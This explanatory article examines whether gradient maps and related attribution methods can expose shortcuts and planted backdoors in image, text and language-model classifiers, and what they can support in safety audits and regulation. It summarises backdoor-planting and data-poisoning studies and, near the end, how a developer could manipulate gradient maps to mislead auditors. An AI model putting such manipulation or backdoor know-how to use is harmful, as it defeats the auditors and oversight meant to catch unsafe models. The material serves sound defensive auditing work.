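When false alarms are rare, a marked tag raises the network's chance of relying on the tag from 10% to 50%, and an unmarked one lowers it to about 1%. When they are common, a marked tag raises the chance only to 11%, so the engineer learns almost nothing from it. An unmarked tag lowers the chance only to about 5%. Testing maps only on networks known to use the shortcut cannot reveal this problem, because the detection rate is 90% in both rows.

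### When the image does not contain the shortcut

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues imitate this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean images. High similarity would mean that the spurious network's maps give no sign of trouble.

For plain gradients and the tag, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. The paper nevertheless concludes that the methods fail to reveal an unknown shortcut. This is probably right, but the similarity measure doesn't establish it. Maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and the paper doesn't make that comparison. The engineer also has no normal network to compare hers with, so she might not recognise her maps as wrong even if they differ from a normal network's.

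*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows the same difficulty when the shortcut is missing from the image being explained. A classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training images, and then often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM maps of these mistakes could not show the missing patch, but tracing the predictions back to the training images that had influenced them did reveal it.

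Feature leakage might give plain gradients an advantage here. The gradient map of an X-ray with no tag might still show a bright spot in the corner where tags usually go. Leakage, otherwise a nuisance, would then be a clue to the shortcut, but none of these studies tested whether anyone would notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested people with SmoothGrad, not plain gradients. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

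| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious network. SmoothGrad seems to have made people somewhat more cautious, but their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and the warning did not lower it further. Only the group that saw TCAV and received the warning rejected the network. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can expose a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

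Concept methods can also go wrong by themselves. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at increasing rates, so that classifiers could rely less and less on real concepts. On celebrity photos, one concept method's weights for the real concepts rose sharply when the shortcut rate reached 100%, even though the classifier's accuracy on clean images had collapsed by then.

### Planted words and the choice of one score per word

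Text classifiers offer a cleaner test, because a planted word is localised and easy to recognise. But the network represents each word as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the gradient has an entry for each number. To highlight words, researchers must first reduce each word's entries to one score.

Three common ways to turn a word's gradient into a single score are to take its length (the square root of its summed squares), to average its entries, and to use gradient times input, which multiplies each entry by the matching number in the word's embedding and adds up the results. If a word's gradient is (3, −3) and its embedding is (1, 1), the length is about 4.2, but the other two scores are both 0. The same word can therefore look important or irrelevant, depending on the formula.

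Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured how much this matters. They added 20% more examples to collections of film reviews and online comments, each with invented words that determined the label:

- A single word gave away the label.
- A word gave away the label only if another special word was also present.
- Two words gave away the label by their order.

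The networks scored at least 99.7% on test examples where only the planted words predicted the label, while networks trained without the planted words scored 50%. As with label reassignment, accuracy that high is impossible without using the shortcut. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the networks had also learned the real task.

The next table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted in short film reviews, based on the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the others. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

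| Network and score | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, average of gradient | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, length of gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, average of gradient | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient found the planted words almost perfectly, while gradient times input did badly. For the LSTM, gradient times input did better than the gradient's length. The BERT result is surprising because *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes gradient times input as a better-performing alternative to the raw gradient, introduced in 2017. Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline did no better than gradient times input on BERT. A better baseline helped, but Integrated Gradients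 still did much worse than the gradient's length.

Bastings and colleagues guess that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. That doesn't explain why gradient times input fails on the same network. It may fail because it estimates the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero, and a zero embedding is not a neutral input for BERT.

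The choice has misled other researchers. Bastings and colleagues point to a study that averaged the gradient entries and found single planted words at the top of the ranking only 12% to 13% of the time. The averaging caused the low score, but readers could easily have concluded that gradients can't find shortcuts in BERT. The equivalent step for images is a much smaller reduction, from three colour channels to one score per pixel.

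This is the best result for plain gradients in any of these experiments, and it comes close to finding an unknown shortcut. Someone reading the rankings would notice an odd word at the top of every one, even without suspecting it in advance. However, every test example contained the shortcut, and each score comes from a single training run of a network that had learned it. The scores also can't rule out that BERT's gradient is just as large at unfamiliar words the model ignores.

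Classifiers also rely less completely on real shortcuts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in about 0.3% of the film reviews used to train GPT-2, a transformer, as a classifier. Inserting the name linked to bad reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on good ones from 84% to 54%. The network was using both the name and the rest of the text. Under the thresholds of Adebayo and colleagues, a network with such mixed reliance could be classed as neither spurious nor normal, so their experiments would have left it out.

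To find such names, Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in GPT-2's later layers, where attention heads are the components that move information between words. They scored each word by its contribution through these heads, not by its gradient.

### Planted triggers and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted backdoors in ImageNet classifiers. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network label the photograph "bullfrog". They added such patches to 1 in 3,000 training images, at random positions, and the four patch triggers then worked 92% to 98% of the time.

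The attribution methods ran under ideal conditions, on 100 images that already contained a trigger. Each map was scored by its correlation with a mask of the trigger patch, and a simple edge detector served as the baseline. Of 16 methods, only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five others, including plain gradients, beat it on average by a modest margin. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did not, so plain gradients did better than these more complex variants here too.

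The scoring favours occlusion, which covers solid blocks, over a gradient that marks only the emoji's eyes and mouth. Two of the triggers were also meant to work on only one kind of object. A green star, for example, turned a wallet into an orangutan, so a faithful map would mark the wallet as well as the star, and the mask would count the wallet as an error. Because the patches could appear anywhere, feature leakage may also have spread the gradients over the rest of the image. The comparison is still useful, because a map that barely improves on an edge detector gives a searcher little information about the network.

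Casper and colleagues have a more basic objection to maps, which is that a map describes how the network handles an image someone already has. If the trigger is in that image, the network's answers may reveal as much as the map does. They therefore tested nine tools that generate images likely to set off a given class. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. With the best tools, people did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but no tool got them above 50%. None of the tools worked for style triggers, which change the whole image (for example, by giving it the texture of elephant skin) and so are spread out like the blurred background.

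### Comparing many inputs

Recent methods look for unknown shortcuts by searching for patterns across a dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises earlier work for inspecting maps one image at a time, mostly without statistical tests. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests whether the rankings differ between networks. This could give the engineer the comparison her case lacks, but she would need other networks for the same task.

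*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. The researchers planted five misleading sounds, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these but reported the fourth, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers without shortcuts. That is encouraging given what happened with the hospital tags, although five planted sounds is a small test.

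*UNMASK* (2026) screens for possible shortcuts in text without using maps. It takes examples that contain a cue but whose true label differs from the one associated with that cue, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often than it does when the cue is absent. This tests the network's behavior, but only for cues already on the method's list and only if the data contain such examples. If a tag in the hand X-rays had appeared only on pre-puberty images, there would have been no such examples to test.

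Hasić, Wang and colleagues (*Which Modality Decides?*, 2026) also avoid gradients, in their case for networks that read images and text together. They use generative models to edit the image and the text until the prediction changes, then measure how much of the change is due to each. A person then reviews the inputs with an unusual balance between the two, along with the edits. In classifiers built on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, they planted shortcuts such as a hospital marker on 6% of X-ray studies. Given one X-ray where the classifier used the marker and one where it did not, the method ranks the first as more suspicious essentially every time.

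The reviewer doesn't need to know about the marker beforehand, because the edit that changes the prediction shows where it is. But the method detects the marker because it is rare. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut may look typical, and the method would treat a tag on every pre-puberty X-ray as normal.

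## What a gradient map can support in a safety audit

An auditor can use a gradient map as certain evidence of how a classifier's score responds to very small changes at one particular input. The map also predicts the effect of somewhat larger changes, with an error the auditor can bound using calculus.

### How the error grows with the step

Suppose someone changes the input x by δ. The gradient predicts that the score f will change by ∇f(x)·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its input. The error of this prediction satisfies

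|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ ½M‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and M is the greatest curvature of the score on the straight line from x to x + δ. (Curvature here is the size of the matrix of second derivatives, which limits how fast the gradient can change along the line.)

For the score x₁x₂, used earlier as an example, the curvature is 1 everywhere. At the input (3, 0.5), the gradient is (0.5, 3).

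| Change in (x₁, x₂) | Predicted change in score | True change | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.035 | 0.0351 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (−3, −0.5) | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.625 |

In the first three rows, making the step ten times as long makes the error 100 times as large. In the last row, where both inputs are set to zero, the error is well below the bound.

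The score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input. Within one linear piece, the gradient at an input x predicts exactly how a change δ to the input alters the score. The piece ends where one of the network's units switches on or off. If a unit receives the value z, and the gradient of z with respect to the input has length g, the unit is a distance |z|/g from switching. The gradient stays exact in every direction up to the smallest such distance over all the units. A single unit with z = 0.6 and g = 20 limits this distance to 0.03, and an image classifier has a great many units. Once a change crosses into another piece, the error is at most G‖δ‖, where G is the greatest difference between the gradient at x and the gradient anywhere on the line from x to x + δ.

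M and G both depend on how the network behaves along the whole line, but a gradient map describes only the starting point. An auditor therefore can't tell from the map alone how far to trust it.

### Dark regions and bright regions

"The model does not use this region" is probably the claim an auditor would most like to make from a dark area. A made-up network for chest X-rays shows why it doesn't follow. A hospital tag, when present, covers six corner pixels and gives each of them the value 1, while without a tag they are 0. The network adds up the six values to get T and computes

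D = ReLU(T − 2) − ReLU(T − 3),

which is 0 up to T = 2 and 1 from T = 3 upwards. Its evidence from the lungs, L, lies between −1 and 1. It diagnoses pneumonia when the score L + 4D − 2 is positive.

| X-ray | T | Score | Diagnosis | Gradient at the corner pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the tag | 6 | L + 2 | pneumonia | 0 |
| with the tag darkened by 40% | 3.6 | L + 2 | pneumonia | 0 |
| without the tag | 0 | L − 2 | healthy | 0 |

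The tag in the corner alone decides every diagnosis, but that corner is dark on every X-ray's gradient map. The lungs are bright, as a radiologist would hope. Looking at more maps wouldn't help, because small changes to the tag don't affect the score, whether the tag is present or absent. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would find the tag on the tagged X-rays, because it adds up the gradients as the tag's value T goes from 0 (absent) to 6 (present).

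The claim that the model relied on a bright region fails for a different reason. In the earlier example of a patch whose two numbers cancel, the gradient was as large on the patch as on the signal, yet zeroing the whole patch left the score unchanged. The score was linear, so the gradient had no approximation error that could explain the failure. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in standard networks trained on BlockMNIST, whose gradients were large over a patch that could be blanked with almost no effect on the predictions.

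### Claims and the tests that would settle them

| Claim | What a gradient map contributes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slight changes here barely move the score | direct evidence, as long as the error bound is small | make such changes and recompute the score |
| The model ignores this region | very little, because the score may be saturated | swap in the same region from other images, for many images, and compare the scores |
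| The model relied on this region for this prediction | a place to test first | replace the region in this image |
| A tag would change the diagnosis | the effect of the first small step towards a tag | make counterfactual images by pasting the tag onto some X-rays and removing it from others |
| The task requires this feature | nothing | remove the feature from the training data, retrain and compare accuracy |
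| The model will work in other hospitals | suspects, such as a bright corner | measure accuracy on data from hospitals that supplied no training images |
| A hiring model uses sex to predict performance | sensitivity to the recorded entry | change the entry alone, and check whether sex predicts performance in the data |

These tests also have limits. The result of a replacement test applies only to the replacements someone tried, and retraining provides evidence about the task rather than the network under audit. A classifier that is accurate in five new hospitals may still be inaccurate in a sixth.

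The last row needs two checks because a model may use an attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can answer the different questions that a regulator, a physician and a developer may have. The regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring, and the physician whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance. The developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, so as to drop the rest. A gradient map comes closest to answering the developer's question, but it can miss saturated features.

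### Gradients as leads

A gradient map takes much less computation than the tests in the table. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 by 16, so replacing each square once takes 196 runs of the network, and replacing every pair takes 19,110. The gradient takes one forward and one backward run. Using it to choose what to test first can save a lot of work, even if the tests rule out many of the features it highlights, as the false alarms about hospital tags suggest they will.

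Some audits cover only small input changes, such as sensor noise or an attacker's slight alterations to each pixel. The gradient directly estimates the effect of these changes.

Gradients can also help compare two versions of a model. If their maps differ at the same input, the versions differ in local sensitivity there, and a new bright spot is a good reason to run a replacement test. The auditor should compare gradients of log-probabilities, because a developer can change logit gradients without changing any probability. An auditor can conclude less from identical maps. If an earlier version of the X-ray network had the score L and ignored the tag, its map would match the later version's on every X-ray in the collection.

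### Estimates and interventions in language models

In language models, researchers can measure how good such leads are by comparing the gradient's estimate of the effect of changing each internal component with the actual effect. They usually make the change by activation patching. They run the model on two matched prompts, such as two versions of a sentence with the names swapped. Then they replace one component's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measure how the model's preference between two possible next words changes.

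Doing this takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying the gradient at each component by the difference between its outputs on the two prompts. This is gradient times input with a second real prompt as the baseline.

*RelP* (2025) reports how well the estimates correlate with the measured effects on 100 prompts that require the model to choose the right name. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

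| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |

The same method on the same task is nearly perfect for one kind of component and useless for another. The paper's own method, which is related to LRP but replaces the gradients with other coefficients, reaches at least 0.85 in all six cases.

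Results also vary between models of the same type. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the estimates with real patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but for π0.5 it was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Checking the method only on GR00T N1.7 would not have revealed the problem with π0.5.

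Curvature explains much of the error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as

½δᵀHδ + remainder,

where δ is the difference between a component's two outputs and H is the matrix of second derivatives. This first term is the one that the bound above limits. They find that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, downstream of the component, so looking at the component itself is little help. The remainder has a bound that grows with the cube of the step. When they estimated its constant from three points along the path, the bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A true bound never fails, so the exceptions show how hard the constant is to find in practice.

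Zhang and Wang measured the gradient's error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2, the gradient underestimated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4, which ranked it 27th instead of seventh. An auditor who tested only the 20 heads ranked highest by the gradient would have missed that head but found the other 19 in the true top 20.

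The curvature term takes about three times as much computation as a plain gradient, and dividing its size by the estimate gives a warning score. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Adding the term to the estimate usually reduces the error, in the best case from 7.41% to 0.62%. But when the two outputs were far apart, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and Zhang and Wang had to divide the step into five to bring it down to 18%.

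The other remedy is to check some of the estimates by intervention. The obvious choice is to check the largest, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found a better use for part of the budget. Working with the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, they made 256 exact measurements per layer:

1. Divide the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and measure a few from each group.
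2. Take the median error in this sample and add it to every estimate that nobody has checked.
3. Spend the remaining measurements on the largest estimates.

This reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time on only the largest estimates. Applying the median error from the largest estimates to the rest instead worsened the results in eight of nine settings, including tests on two other models.

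Errors in the large estimates are evidently a poor guide to errors in the small ones, and the same is probably true for image classifiers. An auditor who replaces only the image regions that are bright on the map will never discover a saturated tag, so the auditor should also replace some regions chosen without looking at the map.

### Steering a language model's internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions for the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text, in the hope that each one has a clear meaning. Theirs had 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained two probes, small classifiers that use these features to tell positive film reviews from negative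 ones, and computed attributions for the probes. Then they steered GPT-2 itself by increasing one feature at a time and measured how the logit for "wonderful" changed relative to the logit for "awful".

The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and the steering effects for 116 features. The first column uses absolute values, and the second uses signed values.

| Probe and attribution | Importance | Direction |
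|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input (identical here) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear probe: plain weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| MLP probe: SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| MLP probe: Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| MLP probe: gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only four correlations (0.256, 0.279, 0.278 and 0.410) remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed call the agreement on importance moderate for the linear probe, but a correlation near 0.26 is weak by most standards. None of the associations they found with random draws of 20 features remained significant after correction.

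In the study, the attributions explain a probe while the steering measures GPT-2, so the results are weaker evidence against attribution methods than they seem. For a linear probe, all three methods give the exact change in the probe's score when a feature returns to its baseline value. Since the attributions are correct about the probe, their disagreement with the steering results must have other sources, including the difference between the probe and GPT-2. An auditor can learn from this that a correct explanation of a probe may describe the underlying model poorly.

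The near-zero result for direction probably has a more mundane cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed attributions over 2,000 reviews and used the average of 100 other reviews as the baseline. Both sets come from the same collection, so the two averages differ only by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average value of 0.51 in the 2,000 reviews. If its average in the baseline reviews happens to be 0.50, the attribution is +0.02, and if it happens to be 0.52, the attribution is −0.02. The sign is close to a coin toss. The plain weights involve no such averaging, which may be why they did much better on direction. (For a linear probe, these weights are the input gradient.)

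Attributions for single sentences avoid the problem, but their correlation with the direction of the effect was still low, between 0.09 and 0.14, when Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features instead of increasing them.

They also edited sentences so they would know what caused a change in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the changed features from randomly chosen ones fairly well, scoring 0.792 where chance is 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the score was 0.520. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so removing the word usually affected the model even though the attributions did not reveal it. Missing features, such as an absent watermark, are also hard to find with image maps.

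For the MLP probe, the three methods' correlations with one another ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than their correlations with the steering effects. Because the methods share much of their mathematics, an auditor shouldn't count their agreement as independent confirmation.

### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately", as quoted by Haufe and colleagues. It requires this result without prescribing a technique. Good documentation might let a hospital interpret a risk score without a heat map, and a heat map that its doctors misread would not help it use the score appropriately.

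The Act is also only one of the relevant laws. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derive separate requirements for explanations from data protection law, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. A gradient map that meets one set of requirements may not meet the others.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) examined explanations computed after a model's training, which include gradient maps, in its 2025 white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*. The paper accepts that these explanations are useful for research and for improving models, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures "questionable". The BSI wrote it partly for the experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act.

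The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI-based medical devices in the United States. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency stresses transparency and explainability, and wants people other than the end users to understand a device's logic and how to interpret its outputs. The draft consists of nonbinding recommendations and is labeled "Not for Implementation", so it doesn't require anyone to submit an attribution map.

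Aviation rules are also at an early stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is developing "acceptable means of compliance" with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The agency agrees in advance to accept these ways of meeting a rule, so it could in principle use them to approve a particular attribution method. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

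Haufe and colleagues looked at several frameworks for testing and certification, including guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union and a German pre-standard on explainability. They found the frameworks too abstract to give concrete rules for using explanation methods in a particular case. An audited company therefore has a lot of freedom to choose its evidence.

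Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A company could therefore try several methods and submit the most reassuring map. It could also train the model to produce a harmless-looking map, as in the experiments that moved gradients into a corner of the image. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists audits among the activities that such manipulation can mislead.

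Auditors can limit the first problem by choosing the attribution method and its baseline before they see any maps, and by computing the maps themselves. To address the second, they need to test the model's outputs. An auditor who can run the model on altered images can replace the corner of an X-ray and check whether the diagnosis changes, even if the company has manipulated the gradients.
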